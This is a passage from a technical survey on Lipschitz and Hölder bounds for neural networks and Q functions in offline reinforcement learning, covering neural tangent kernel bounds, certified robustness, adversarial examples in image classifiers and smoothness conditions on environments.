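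If training changes only the output weights, the square root disappears. *Lipschitz bounds for integral kernels* (Reverdi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives the exact Lipschitz constant of the feature map for that case. With the scaling used here it is 1, which matches the fourth column of the table.

The square root also follows from the shape of the kernel. For close inputs of length 1, the NTK is about 2 − θ/π, so it has a sharp peak where the two inputs coincide, and the feature distance is proportional to √θ instead of θ. Reverdi and colleagues find that the Gaussian kernel, exp(−d²/2) for inputs at distance d, has a rounded peak and a Lipschitz feature map, while the Laplace kernel, exp(−d), has a sharp peak like the NTK's and a feature map that isn't Lipschitz. At a distance of 0.01, the Gaussian features differ by 0.01 and the Laplace features by 0.14. Fiedler (2023) warns more generally,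 in *Lipschitz and Hölder continuity in Reproducing Kernel Hilbert Spaces*, that a kernel can be Lipschitz while the functions built from it are not.

The square root comes from the ReLU's corner, not from infinite width itself. Bietti and Mairal also consider the softplus, a smoothed ReLU whose slope rises gradually from 0 to 1. For inputs of length 1, its feature map is Lipschitz with a constant of at most 1.75.

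Adding layers does not tighten the bound. For deep convolutional ReLU networks, Bietti and Mairal prove a bound of the same form whose square-root term grows with the number of layers to the power 5/4, so 16 times as many layers can multiply that term by 32. They also measured kernel distances between images of handwritten digits and deformed copies. For small deformations, the distance grew faster under the NTK than under the kernel for training only the last layer, as the theory predicts.

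The lost smoothness lets a network that trains both layers represent rougher functions, which is useful if the true function is rough but harmful if the roughness is noise. On inputs of length 1 with p coordinates, a symmetric function (one with f(x) = f(−x)) belongs to the NTK's function space if it has at least p/2 bounded derivatives. When only the output layer is trained, the condition requires one more bounded derivative.

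### The constant in front

The difference between the trained outputs at x and y is the dot product of the weight change with Φ(x) − Φ(y), so its size is at most the length of the weight change times the distance between the features. The length of the shortest weight change that produces f is the norm of f in the reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), the space of functions that the kernel generates. Fiedler describes this RKHS norm as a Lipschitz constant for distances between features. The square root appears only when we convert those distances into distances between inputs.

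Substituting the trained function into his formula for the norm gives √(YᵀK⁻¹Y), so the whole bound is

|f(x) − f(y)| ≤ √(YᵀK⁻¹Y) · [√(min(‖x‖, ‖y‖) · ‖x − y‖) + 2‖x − y‖]

The norm depends on both the labels and the positions of the training inputs. For example, if two training inputs of length 1 are 0.01 apart and both have the label 0.8, the norm is 0.57 and the bound on the difference between the two outputs is 0.57 × 0.12, or about 0.07. If the same inputs have the labels 0.8 and 0, like the values of the two pushes at the edge of the table, the norm is 9.9 and the bound is about 1.2.

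The inequality also implies that the norm is at least the gap between two labels divided by the distance between their feature vectors. Here that is 0.8/0.081, or 9.9, so this one pair accounts for almost the whole norm. Moving the two inputs to 0.0001 apart raises the norm to about 100. A Lipschitz constant would have to rise a hundredfold, from 80 to 8,000, but the norm rises only tenfold because the distance between the feature vectors shrinks more slowly than the distance between the inputs.

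Adding training examples can't lower the norm, since the shortest weight change that fits all the data also fits any part of it. One noisy pair can therefore raise the bound's constant everywhere. Two records of length 1 that are 0.001 apart, with bootstrapped targets that differ by 1, raise the norm to at least 40. The bound then allows the output to change at least 40 times as much as it would with a norm of 1, even in regions where all the targets agree. The proofs in offline reinforcement learning that apply this bound to Q functions therefore need a value for the norm as well as a small distance.

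### Long inputs

The last row of the table has the same distance as the first, but the inputs are 100 times as long and the bound rises from 0.12 to 1.02. Making an input 100 times as long makes its feature vector 100 times as long too. The angle between the inputs falls to 0.0001, so fewer units switch, but each switch changes the features by 100 times as much.

No single constant therefore makes the square-root bound hold for all inputs. If every input has length at most R, the feature change is at most 3.9 · √(R · ‖x − y‖), so the constant 3.9√R works for all of them. A plain finite ReLU network has a Lipschitz constant even when input length is unlimited.

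However, only the feature part of the bound rises, and the norm can fall to compensate. With labels of 0.8 and 0 on the two inputs of length 100, the norm is about 1.0 and the full bound is 1.02, compared with 9.9 and 1.2 for inputs of length 1. The bound for long inputs is about 8.5 times as large only if the norm is the same in both cases. Changing the unit of every coordinate, say from metres to centimetres, does not affect the full bound, because the features grow and the norm shrinks by the same factor.

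The change in the features also depends on the direction of the movement. Increasing the input's length from 100 to 100.01 along the same line crosses no unit's boundary, so the features change by only 0.014, although the bound is still 1.02.

A network without biases is also limited in that its output at 10x is always 10 times its output at x, a property few Q functions have. Bietti and Mairal suggest adding a coordinate with the same value for every input, which acts as a bias. The lengths and distances in the bound then refer to the extended inputs.

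### What the square root does not rule out

Proposition 3 is about the feature map, not any particular trained network. It implies that for any L, some function with an RKHS norm of 1 has a Lipschitz constant above L. The proof constructs such a function from a weight change of length 1 in the direction Φ(x) − Φ(y). For the pair at a distance of 0.0001, that function changes by 0.008, a slope of 80.

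The function fitted to a finite dataset is nevertheless Lipschitz. It is a weighted sum of kernel functions K(x, n), one for each training input n, and each has a limited slope, even at its sharp peak. In the example with labels 0.8 and 0, the two weights are about 122 and −122. On inputs of length 1, no kernel function has a slope above about 1.32, so the fitted function's Lipschitz constant is at most about 320 for short movements.

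Both bounds hold for this function, and which is smaller depends on the distance. At a distance of 0.01, the square-root bound is 1.2 and the Lipschitz bound is 3.2. At 0.0001, the square-root bound is 0.10 and the Lipschitz bound is 0.03. The square-root bound is useful because the norm can stay moderate when the weights in the sum are large and partly cancel.

### Finite networks lie outside the function space

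Bietti and Mairal note that a network of finite width does not belong to the function space of the infinite-width kernel, and neither does its linear approximation around the starting weights. Both may therefore lack the smoothness that Proposition 4 guarantees for functions in that space, especially away from the training data. Bietti and Mairal suggest that this could be one source of sensitivity to adversarial perturbations, which are small input changes chosen to alter the output.

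A single unit is enough to show the failure for the linear approximation. Suppose the unit has input weights (1, 0) and an output weight of 1, ignoring the scaling factor, and training changes the input weights to (1, 0.1). At the input (0.001, 1) the unit is on before training, so the linear approximation gives 0.001 + 0.1 = 0.101. At (−0.001, 1) the unit is off before training, so its gradient is zero and the approximation gives 0. The approximation is discontinuous, so neither a Lipschitz nor a square-root bound can hold for it. The actual network computes ReLU(x₁ + 0.1x₂), which gives 0.101 and 0.099. It has no jump between these inputs because the boundary where the unit turns on has moved with the weights, whereas the approximation keeps the old boundary. At infinite width each jump in the approximation becomes infinitely small, but their combined effect is the reason the bound has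 a square root.

The finite network is always Lipschitz, with a constant no larger than the product of its weight norms. In that sense it is smoother than the infinite-width theory guarantees. But the constant can be so large that the Lipschitz bound is weaker than the square-root bound at ordinary distances. At a distance of 0.01, a Lipschitz constant of 10,000 allows the output to change by 100, while the square-root bound with a norm of 9.9 allows 1.2. To use the 1.2 figure for the finite network, one would need to prove that the network's outputs are close to those of the kernel's function at both inputs. If they are within 0.05 everywhere in the region, for instance, the bound becomes 1.2 + 2 × 0.05 = 1.3.

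Experiments give mixed results on how closely finite networks match the infinite-width limit. Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models*, reported excellent agreement between networks of practical size and their linear approximations. Arora and colleagues found that the linear approximation can lose 5 percentage points of accuracy even when telling aeroplanes from cars. Jacot and colleagues found that, over 200 training steps, the kernel grew noticeably in a network with 500 units per layer but stayed almost fixed in one with 10,000.

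Liu, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *Issues with Neural Tangent Kernel Approach to Neural Networks*, trained networks 10,000 units wide on simulated data. Networks with one hidden layer had an average error of 0.207, compared with 0.063 for the matching kernel. The comparison favours the kernel because the data were simulated from that kernel, and because the theory assumes unlimited training time while the networks trained for 3,000 passes over the data. It still shows that a width of 10,000 and a small learning rate don't ensure a close match between network and kernel.

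Even a good match in average error would be weak evidence of smoothness at short range, because two functions can differ by at most 0.01 everywhere and still have very different slopes.

A broader objection is that useful networks don't stay near their starting weights. Bietti and Mairal note that early layers in image networks learn to detect features such as edges, which a fixed kernel can't describe. *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* concludes that a fixed kernel "cannot be the crux of deep learning". The kernel is still useful for studying real networks. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) describes researchers measuring it in finite networks as a diagnostic, which, unlike the square-root bound, doesn't require the kernel to stay constant.

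### Moving targets

The theory so far assumes fixed labels, but bootstrapped targets change as the network learns. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (St-Arnaud, Carvalho and Farnadi, 2026) extends the NTK to this case. It uses a technique from deep Q-learning, a standard method that trains a network to estimate the Q function. A frozen copy of the network supplies the targets for a while, and then a newer copy replaces it.

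Their formulation divides training time into intervals. Within an interval, the batch of data and the frozen copy stay the same, so the targets are fixed numbers and training is ordinary kernel regression. They prove that, at infinite width, the kernel remains constant even though the batches and targets change from one interval to the next. They also derive an exact formula for the learned Q function. If an interval starts at time s with estimate Q_s and has targets T on a batch X, then at a later time t in the interval

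Q_t(x) = Q_s(x) + k(x)ᵀ K⁻¹ (I − e^(−(t−s)K)) (T − Q_s(X))

where I is the identity matrix and the last bracket holds the gaps between the targets and the current estimates. Suppose that the batch has one state-action pair with a kernel value of 1, an estimate of 0 and a target of 0.9. The estimate is then 0.57 after one unit of time and 0.86 after three. When a new copy replaces the frozen one, the target may change, and the estimate starts moving towards the new value.

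The results assume deterministic transitions and an invertible kernel matrix. St-Arnaud and colleagues also call the training objective smooth and strongly convex within each interval. These terms describe how the error falls during training and don't limit how much the estimates at two nearby inputs can differ.

We can derive such a limit from the formula. Within one interval, the change in the learned Q function has an RKHS norm of at most √(GᵀK⁻¹G), where G lists the gaps at the start of the interval. The norm of the total change is at most the sum of these bounds. Fifty intervals with a bound of 2 each would give a total bound of 100, so the guarantee can weaken as training goes on, unless the gaps shrink or we calculate the norm of the final function directly.

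They also do not prove that the estimates approach the true Q function. In the two-state example from Fujimoto and colleagues, the estimate of 90 already matches its target, so the formula never changes it, although the true value is 0.

St-Arnaud and colleagues tested the formula in a small grid world where the program has to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. The training loss jumped whenever new data arrived, then quickly fell back to almost zero. This confirms that the estimates follow their targets, but the loss would also be zero in the two-state example.

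## Computed bounds and measured sensitivity in trained networks

The exact Lipschitz constant of most trained networks would take too long to compute, but it can be bounded from above and below. An upper bound comes from a calculation that covers every input, while a lower bound comes from particular inputs. For example, if the output changes five times as fast as the input somewhere, the constant is at least 5. The two bounds can be close on small networks but can differ by a factor of 10⁴⁰ on large ones.

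### Upper bounds tighter than the norm product

The product of the layers' weight norms is the upper bound that takes the least computation, but it is usually loose. Luo and colleagues list convex relaxation and relaxed integer programming among the alternatives. These methods use properties of the ReLU that are not included in the product.

When a ReLU's input changes, its output changes by between 0 and 1 times as much. A semidefinite program, a type of optimisation over matrices, can search for the smallest bound L that follows from this fact for all the units together. For example, the network ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) computes the absolute value of x and has a norm product of 2. If x rises by 1, the first unit's output changes by between 0 and 1 and the second's by between −1 and 0, so the sum changes by at most 1. The program finds this bound, which is exact.

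For ReLU(x) − ReLU(x), which is always 0, the program also gives 1. That is half the norm product, but the true constant is 0. The program allows one unit to be on while the other is off, which can't happen because both receive the same input.

Branch and bound avoids this error by splitting the problem into cases. If the first unit is on, x is positive, so the second unit is on too and the slope is 1 − 1 = 0. If the first unit is off, both are off and the slope is again 0, so the constant is 0. In a larger network, the algorithm computes a quick upper bound for each case, drops the cases whose bound is below a slope it has already found, and splits the rest. It can stop early with a valid upper bound, and if it finishes, the answer is exact.

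The tighter methods take much more computation. The norm product needs only one spectral norm per layer. In contrast, the matrix in the semidefinite program has a row and a column for every hidden unit, so 10,000 units give 100 million entries, and each split in branch and bound can double the number of cases. A related problem, deciding whether any input change within a given distance alters a classifier's answer, is NP-complete for ReLU networks. Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) say in *Lipschitz Thinking* that this rules out real-time use on networks of interesting size. For large networks, the norm product is often the only practical upper bound.

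### From an upper bound to a certificate

A classifier gives each class a score and picks the class with the highest one. The margin is the gap between the highest score and the runner-up. If the scores have Lipschitz constant L, no input change shorter than

margin / (√2 · L)

can alter the predicted class. The √2 is there because the most efficient way to close the gap is to lower one score and raise the other equally, so a score change of length 1 closes a gap of √2. With a margin of 1 and a constant of 1, the certified radius is about 0.71. If we only know that the constant is at most 100, the certified radius is about 0.0071.

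Overestimating the Lipschitz constant weakens a certificate but leaves it valid, while underestimating it can make the certificate false. The usual method of estimating a spectral norm, repeated multiplication, approaches the norm from below, and Brau and colleagues warn that stopping it early inflates the certified radius. They also describe an audit that found exploitable errors in a published certification program. In one demonstration, the program certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at a radius of 1.58, although changes within that distance could make the network fail on an even larger share.

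A small constant is not enough for a useful certificate. Dividing every score of a classifier with constant L by L reduces the constant to 1 without changing the predictions, but the margins shrink by the same factor, so the certified radii stay the same. A learned Q function can't be rescaled this way because its outputs have to match sums of rewards, so the size of the constant itself matters for value estimates.

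### Searching for damaging changes

In *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) computed upper bounds on the sensitivity of the layers of AlexNet, a leading image classifier at the time. The bounds for its eight weight layers ranged from 2.75 for the first to 11 for the fifth, and their product is about 793,000, leaving out the normalisation layers. Szegedy and colleagues noted that small bounds would have ruled out damaging input changes, but large bounds don't prove that such changes exist.

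They then searched directly for the smallest change to the pixels of a correctly classified image that makes the network output a chosen wrong label. Unlike training, the search keeps the weights fixed and follows the gradient with respect to the pixels. It minimises the network's loss on the wrong label plus a penalty on the size of the change, and adjusts the penalty to keep the change as small as possible. Each image needs many gradient evaluations, and the result may not be the smallest change that works.

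For every network and image they tried, Szegedy and colleagues found a hard-to-see change that caused a misclassification. On 64 images, the average change needed to make AlexNet misclassify an image was 0.0065 per pixel value on a scale from 0 to 1, which is less than two of the 256 brightness levels in an ordinary image file. The network had classified the original images shown in the paper correctly, but it labeled all the altered versions "ostrich". Szegedy and colleagues called such inputs adversarial examples.

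Random changes did far less damage than tailored ones. One network for handwritten digits, with a test error of 1.64%, misclassified every training image after tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel. Random noise of 0.1 per pixel caused no errors, and noise of 0.3 caused errors on 5% of the images, so a test with random noise would have missed the problem.

Changes that caused errors in one network also caused errors in another trained on different data. Szegedy and colleagues trained two networks on separate halves of the digit data. They took changes tailored to the first network, enlarged them to 0.1 per pixel and applied them to the second, which misclassified 43% of the images. Random noise of the same size caused an error rate of 2.7%.

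These results undermined the common assumption of local smoothness, that a network that works well on test images also gives the right answer very close to its training images. When an invisible change to a correctly classified training image causes an error, the whole error comes from the change in the learned function, because the error at the original image is zero and the correct class stays the same. The networks are continuous, although Szegedy and colleagues described them as "fairly discontinuous". Their outputs change quickly enough in some directions to cross a class boundary within a tiny distance.

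An adversarial example also gives a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant. In an example from Brau and colleagues, a 56-layer classifier has a margin of 10.2 on one image, and the margin falls to 0 within a distance of about 0.07. Its Lipschitz constant is therefore at least 10.2/(√2 × 0.07), or about 103. On the same image, a network built to have a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 has a certified radius of about 0.24, more than three times the distance at which the ordinary network fails.

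### Measuring gradients across a dataset

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed both bounds for networks trained without any constraint on smoothness. They used the norm product as the upper bound. For the lower bound, they computed the gradient of the outputs with respect to the input at each training example and took the largest. This gradient is a matrix because a classifier has several outputs, so they measured its size by its spectral norm.

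Comparing pairs of training examples would also give a lower bound on the Lipschitz constant, but a weaker one than the largest gradient gives. For one small network, the largest ratio of output change to input change between two examples was 8.8, while the largest gradient norm was 19.4.

Measuring gradients on large networks takes a lot of computation. ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, has about 1.2 million training images, and the gradient for each is a matrix of 1,000 by 150,528 numbers. Khromov and Singh estimate that computing the gradients for all the images would take almost as much computation as training the network, so they used 200,000 images instead. In a check on ResNet18, an 18-layer image classifier, random samples of that size gave a maximum gradient norm about 10.5% below that of the full set.

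For ResNet50, a 50-layer residual network, the upper and lower bounds ended up about 40 orders of magnitude apart. The upper bound was already around 10²⁷ before training. That range includes almost every value of practical interest, so Khromov and Singh looked for evidence of where the Lipschitz constant lies within it.

Blending pairs of the 1,000 ImageNet images where ResNet18 had its largest gradients produced images with larger gradients, but by less than a factor of 2. In a toy problem with two input coordinates, the largest gradient over a million points covering the whole region was 144, compared with 136 at the training points and a norm product of 389. For small image classifiers, moving the inputs to nearby adversarial examples changed the lower bound by less than 6%.

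Khromov and Singh conclude that the lower bound is much closer than the upper bound to the constant that matters for realistic inputs. This is convincing for inputs that resemble the data, since a factor of 2 is negligible next to 10⁴⁰, but it isn't guaranteed, because a finite sample can miss a narrow steep region. Their experiments also don't cover reinforcement learning, which they suggest as future work. Policies trained that way tend to end up in such regions.

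### Training, width and label noise

Networks become more sensitive to changes in their input as they train. In a fully connected network with 256 hidden units, the lower bound on sensitivity grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 hidden units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold. Even for a very wide network, sensitivity at the start of training is therefore a poor estimate of sensitivity at the end.

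Widening a network can first raise the lower bound and then reduce it. Khromov and Singh trained convolutional networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. In one set of runs, the lower bound rose from 148 at width 5 to 756 at width 10, then fell to 106 at width 40. The bound peaks near the point where the network has about as many weights as there are training images. A network of that size can only just fit the data, which leaves it little freedom to do so smoothly. A larger network can fit the data in many ways, and training tends to find a smoother one.

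The norm product usually followed the same pattern, but for fully connected networks on a small dataset it seemed to start rising again at large widths. This rise matches the norm product's growth in the infinite-width calculation.

The lower bound first rose and then fell as the share of shuffled CIFAR-10 labels increased from 0% to 100%. The rise is expected, because fitting noisy labels requires a steeper function. The bound fell once there was too much noise for the network to fit. The best the network can do then is give nearly the same output for every input, which makes the function almost flat. Wider networks could fit more noise before the bound fell, and they fitted random labels more smoothly than narrow ones. A small measured gradient can therefore mean that a network has fitted the data smoothly or that it has failed to fit it.

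### Transformers with an enforced bound

Ordinary attention has no finite norm product to compare with measured gradients. In *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025) changed the architecture to give it one and limited the resulting bound throughout training.

They removed layer normalisation and divided the attention scores by the number of features instead of its square root. In a network with N layers, they replaced each residual connection with a weighted average, (N − 1)/N times the input plus 1/N times the block's output. If the block has constant 1, the average has constant at most 1, whereas an ordinary residual connection could double the bound. After every training step, they shrank any weight matrix whose norm exceeded a chosen cap.

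Computing the bound for the whole network takes two passes. The first pass bounds the size of the features at each layer, because the slope of attention depends on the size of its inputs. The second uses those sizes to bound the slope of each block by a constant B, and multiplies the bound so far by (N − 1)/N + B/N, where N is the number of blocks. With 12 blocks of constant 1, the bound stays at 1. With 12 blocks of constant 100, each block multiplies it by 9.25, and it reaches about 390 billion.

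The bounds limit the change in the network's scores relative to the change in its token vectors, and they measure distance by the root-mean-square change in the most affected token. Newhouse and colleagues trained models with 145 million parameters to predict the next token of internet text:

| Model | Upper bound on the constant | Next tokens predicted correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Weight cap of 1 | 10 | 21.2% |
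| Weight cap of 8 | 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% |
| Weight cap of 16 | 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% |
| Unconstrained baseline | none | 39.4% |

The model that matched the baseline also needed four times as much training text. Its bound is useless as a guarantee because it limits the change in the output to 1 only when two inputs are within 10⁻²⁶⁴ of each other, a smaller difference than the number formats used in training can represent.

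The true constant may be far smaller than the computed bound of 10²⁶⁴. Across a batch of 393,000 tokens, the largest feature value inside this model was 160, compared with 148,480 in the baseline, so its features stayed far from the worst case that the bound allows for. This evidence is indirect because feature size does not measure how quickly the output changes with the input, and the paper reports no lower bound on the constant.

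A cap on the computed bound excludes every network whose bound exceeds it, even if the network's true constant is small. The 21.2% could therefore mean that good language models have to be steep, or only that the computed bound is loose.

On smaller tasks, a low bound reduced performance less. A small transformer trained on Shakespeare's text had a bound below 2 and reached a loss of 1.29, better than a published baseline's 1.47, although Newhouse and colleagues caution that the baseline may not have been tuned carefully. On CIFAR-10, they compared two fully connected networks that both classified about 45% of the images correctly. The network with a bound of 15.2 kept its accuracy under larger adversarial changes than the one with a bound of 7,619. An accuracy of 45% is low for CIFAR-10, so this comparison doesn't show that a strong classifier can have a tight bound without losing accuracy.

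### Certified accuracy on images

Image classifiers designed for certification do much better than transformers. Certified accuracy at a given radius is the share of test images that the network classifies correctly and certifies to at least that radius. *LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) reports some of the best results for networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant. Its network uses no attention or convolutions, and its weight matrices are orthogonal, so they preserve the length of every vector. No layer increases the distance between two inputs, so the product of the layers' constants is 1. The layers also shrink signals very little, which keeps this bound fairly tight.

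| Test images | Parameters | Accuracy on unaltered images | Certified at 0.14 | Certified at 0.28 | Certified at 0.42 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 512 million | 92.7% | 81.7% | 68.6% | 55.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 512 million | 63.6% | 55.2% | 39.2% | 28.3% |
| Tiny-ImageNet | 256 million | 45.5% | 35.0% | 25.9% | 18.0% |
| ImageNet | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | not reported | not reported |

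(For the two CIFAR rows, the training data included artificially generated images.)

These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers, and a change of length 0.14 spread evenly over them alters each by about two thirds of one brightness level. Hu and colleagues trained a separate model for a radius of 1 on ImageNet. It classified 41.0% of unaltered images correctly and had a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for the earlier network in their comparison.

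The main alternative is randomised smoothing, which runs a classifier on many noisy copies of an input and takes a vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) calls the two approaches the current leaders for Euclidean distance. Averaging over noise makes any function smoother, so the certificate depends only on the amount of noise and the vote shares, not on the classifier's Lipschitz constant. With noise of standard deviation 0.5 and shares of 90% and 10% for the top two classes, the certified radius is about 0.64. The drawbacks are that the method needs many runs and that the certificate has a small chance of being wrong, because the vote shares are estimates.

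Classifiers without certificates can look more robust than certified ones. According to Brau and colleagues, the best result on CIFAR-10 is 74% accuracy under attack, from a network trained on 300 million generated images. That test limits the largest change to any pixel value instead of the Euclidean distance, so the figure isn't directly comparable with those in the table. The test also covers only the attacks the testers tried. Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certificates at radii comparable to those of convolutional networks.

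A certificate shows only that a prediction is stable near a given input. Brau and colleagues point out that if a classifier is confidently wrong about an image, the certificate guarantees that it stays confidently wrong nearby. Certified accuracy addresses this by checking each prediction against a human label. Offline reinforcement learning usually has no such label for the true value of an action.

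### Using the numbers to settle a question

Suppose we need a learned Q function to change by at most 1 between any two inputs 0.1 apart. A Lipschitz constant of 10 or less is enough. If the norm product is 8, the network meets the requirement for every such pair, including untested ones. If the norm product is 10,000, we can't tell whether it does, because the true constant might still be 3.

If a search finds two inputs 0.1 apart whose estimates differ by 1.5, the network fails the requirement, however many other pairs pass. A single gradient of 15 proves that the constant is above 10, but it doesn't prove that the network fails, because the steep stretch might be too short for the output to change by more than 1. If the search finds nothing, the network may still fail on pairs the search didn't check.

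An average gradient of 2 over a million sampled inputs doesn't show whether the network meets the requirement. The gradient could be 2 at every input, or 1 at all but one input and about a million at that one. Khromov and Singh therefore treat the average as insufficient on its own for claims about the Lipschitz constant. The largest gradient in the same sample would reveal the steep input, but neither number covers inputs outside the sample.

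## Proofs about the environment: when true values change slowly

Bounding the error at a new input requires a limit on how fast both the true Q function and the learned one can change. If rewards and transitions change gradually enough, a simple formula gives the limit for the true Q function. In many control problems they don't, and true values can change sharply over tiny distances or even jump.

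### The classical condition

Let L_R be the Lipschitz constant of the reward as a function of the state-action pair. Let L_P be the Lipschitz constant of the transitions, so that two pairs at distance d lead to next states at most L_P · d apart. If transitions are random, each pair leads to a distribution of next states. We usually measure how far apart two such distributions are by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance we would have to move probability to turn one into the other. If the same random gust of wind shifts both next states by the same amount, the Wasserstein distance is the distance between the next states without the gust.

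Value iteration computes the true Q function of a known environment. It starts with an estimate of 0 everywhere, then repeatedly replaces each pair's estimate with its reward plus γ times the best estimate at the next state. Zhu and Yu (2026), in *Residuals-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, track the Lipschitz constant through these rounds. Take two pairs at distance d. Their rewards differ by at most L_R · d. Their next states are at most L_P · d apart, so the best estimates there differ by at most the old constant times L_P · d, because the best action at one next state is worth nearly as much at the other. Therefore

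new constant ≤ L_R + γ · L_P · (old constant)

With γ = 0.9 and L_R = L_P = 1, the constant goes from 0 to 1, 1.9, 2.71 and so on, and approaches 10. With L_P = 1.2 it goes to 1, 2.08, 3.25 and keeps growing. If γL_P is below 1, the limit is

L_R / (1 − γL_P)

and this is a Lipschitz constant for the optimal Q function, the one that assumes the best action at every later step. Zhu and Yu prove it for two states with the same action. *Off-Policy Interval Estimation with Lipschitz Value Iteration* (2020) gives the same constant for state-action pairs. A short proof in *Geometry of Drifting MDPs with Path-Integral Stability Certificates* (2026) extends the result for states to environments that drift over time, provided that L_R and L_P hold at every moment.

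The table gives the constant for L_R = 1.

| Discount factor | L_P = 0.9 | L_P = 1 | L_P = 1.1 | L_P = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 5.3 | 10 | 100 | no bound |
| 0.99 | 9.2 | 100 | no bound | no bound |

At a discount factor of 0.99, the condition holds only if differences between states grow by at most about 1% per step. Zhu and Yu use that discount factor in their experiments on CartPole, where a program balances a pole on a moving cart. In the standard simulation, a small lean grows by about 8% per step if the cart does nothing to correct it. L_P is therefore at least about 1.08, whatever units the state is measured in, so the condition fails.

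The optimal Q function can still be smooth when this condition fails, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary. Suppose the next state is 2s + a, the reward is −|s|, and the discount factor is 0.9. Then L_P is 2 and γL_P is 1.8, so the condition fails. But the action −2s brings the next state to 0, so the optimal Q function is −|s| − 0.9 · |2s + a|, whose slope in s never exceeds 2.8. The derivation does not account for this because it applies the same action in both states, and here the best actions differ. *Efficient Model-free Reinforcement Learning in Metric Spaces* (2019) assumes a smooth optimal Q function directly, a weaker requirement than smooth rewards and transitions.

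### A fixed policy needs more

Many offline methods estimate the Q function of a particular policy instead of the optimal one. Le Lan, Bellemare and Castro (2021), in *Metrics and continuity in reinforcement learning*, give the stricter condition for this case, which they credit to Rachelson and Lagoudakis. If the policy has Lipschitz constant L_π and γL_P(1 + L_π) is below 1, the Q function of the policy has a constant of at most

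L_R / (1 − γL_P(1 + L_π))

The extra factor arises because the policy's action depends on the state. Moving the state by d moves the action by up to L_π · d, so the state-action pair moves by up to (1 + L_π) · d. With γ = 0.9 and L_R = L_P = 1, a policy with L_π = 0.1 has a constant of 100, ten times the constant for the optimal value function, and at L_π = 0.12 the bound no longer exists. If the policy ignores the state, L_π = 0 and the condition reduces to the classical one.

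The optimal Q function can change slowly even when the optimal policy isn't smooth, because the best action changes only where two actions are equally good. The value of the state can have a kink there, but no jump. A policy that isn't optimal can switch between actions of unequal value. In an example from Le Lan and colleagues, one action is worth s, the other s + 1, and the policy switches from the first to the second at s = 0, so the value of the state jumps by 1 there.

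Such jumps are hard to avoid with a finite list of actions. Le Lan and colleagues prove that if a deterministic policy chooses from such a list and is continuous over a connected set of states, it must take the same action in all of them. Even "push left if the pole leans left, otherwise push right" is discontinuous. The problem is worse for a policy that maximises a learned Q function. Such a policy switches actions where their estimated values are equal, but if the estimates are wrong, the true values can differ there, so the policy's true value can jump.

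### Past the threshold

If γL_P exceeds 1, the proof of Lipschitz continuity fails, but values can still be continuous. In *On the continuity and smoothness of the value function in reinforcement learning*, Harder and Peitz (2024) study the value function of a fixed policy, which gives the expected discounted rewards from each state. They treat the policy as part of the environment, so a single constant L limits how much two runs can separate in one step. They also assume that no two states are more than D apart.

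Two runs that start d apart are at most L^t · d apart after t steps, and never more than D. They therefore need at least ln(D/d)/ln L steps to separate completely. By then, the discount factor has reduced the weight of rewards to (d/D)^β, where

β = ln(1/γ) / ln L

If the reward is Lipschitz and L exceeds 1/γ, the value function is Hölder continuous with exponent β. If L is exactly 1/γ, it is Hölder continuous with every exponent below 1, but the Hölder constant grows without limit as the exponent approaches 1.

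Their main example is the logistic map, which sends a state x between 0 and 1 to 4x(1 − x). Its slope is at most 4, so L = 4. Nearby runs separate quickly. Starting from 0.300 and 0.301, the states after eight steps are about 0.448 and 0.719. With a reward of x and any discount factor of at least 1/2, the value function is nowhere differentiable, even though the reward and the map are both simple polynomials.

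The table compares this map, at a discount factor of 0.8, with a system that diverges much more slowly but has a discount factor of 0.99. In both cases the states lie in an interval of length 1 and the reward has constant 1.

| | Logistic map | Slower divergence |
|---|---|---|
| Discount factor | 0.8 | 0.99 |
| L | 4 | 1.1 |
| Exponent β | 0.161 | 0.105 |
| Steps for a gap of 0.001 to reach 1 | 5 | 72 |
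| Largest possible difference in value | 5 | 100 |
| Bound at distance 0.001 | 1.96 | 54 |
| Distance at which the bound is 1% of the largest difference | 10⁻¹³ | 4 × 10⁻²⁰ |

The slower system has the weaker guarantee because its discount factor gives so much weight to distant rewards. Rewards 72 steps away still keep 48% of their weight. Both exponents are far below the exponent of 1/2 in the square-root bound for wide networks. Halving the bound requires shrinking the distance about 74-fold for the logistic map and more than 700-fold for the slower system.

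These bounds are weak partly because true values can differ sharply between nearby states. In the logistic map, a run that starts at 0 stays there and has a value of 0, while a run that starts at 0.001 has a value of about 1.2. The bound on the difference in value at that distance is 1.96.

Harder and Peitz also prove that, in continuous time and with a linear reward, no tighter bound is possible without more information about the system. They construct a system that reaches the bound exactly, in which states between 0 and D move away from 0 at the fastest permitted rate until they reach D and stay there. For discrete time, Harder and Peitz use the map x^L, which moves every state except 1 towards 0. With L = 1.5 and a discount factor of 0.9, the values at 1 and 0.999 differ by 1.95, compared with a bound of 2.24.

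The same reasoning applies to Q functions, since a Q value is a reward plus the discounted value of the next state. *Tight Performance Guarantees of Imitator Policies with Continuous Actions* (2022) proves that a policy's Q function is Hölder continuous whenever the environment and the policy are Lipschitz, even when the stricter condition on γL_P(1 + L_π) fails.

Noise can make the value function differentiable again. Harder and Peitz add a small Gaussian disturbance to the state before each transition, so the value of a state becomes an average over a neighbourhood. This average changes gradually even if the original values do not. Their formula for the gradient implies that, in one dimension, the slope is at most about

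L_R + 0.4 · γ · W/σ

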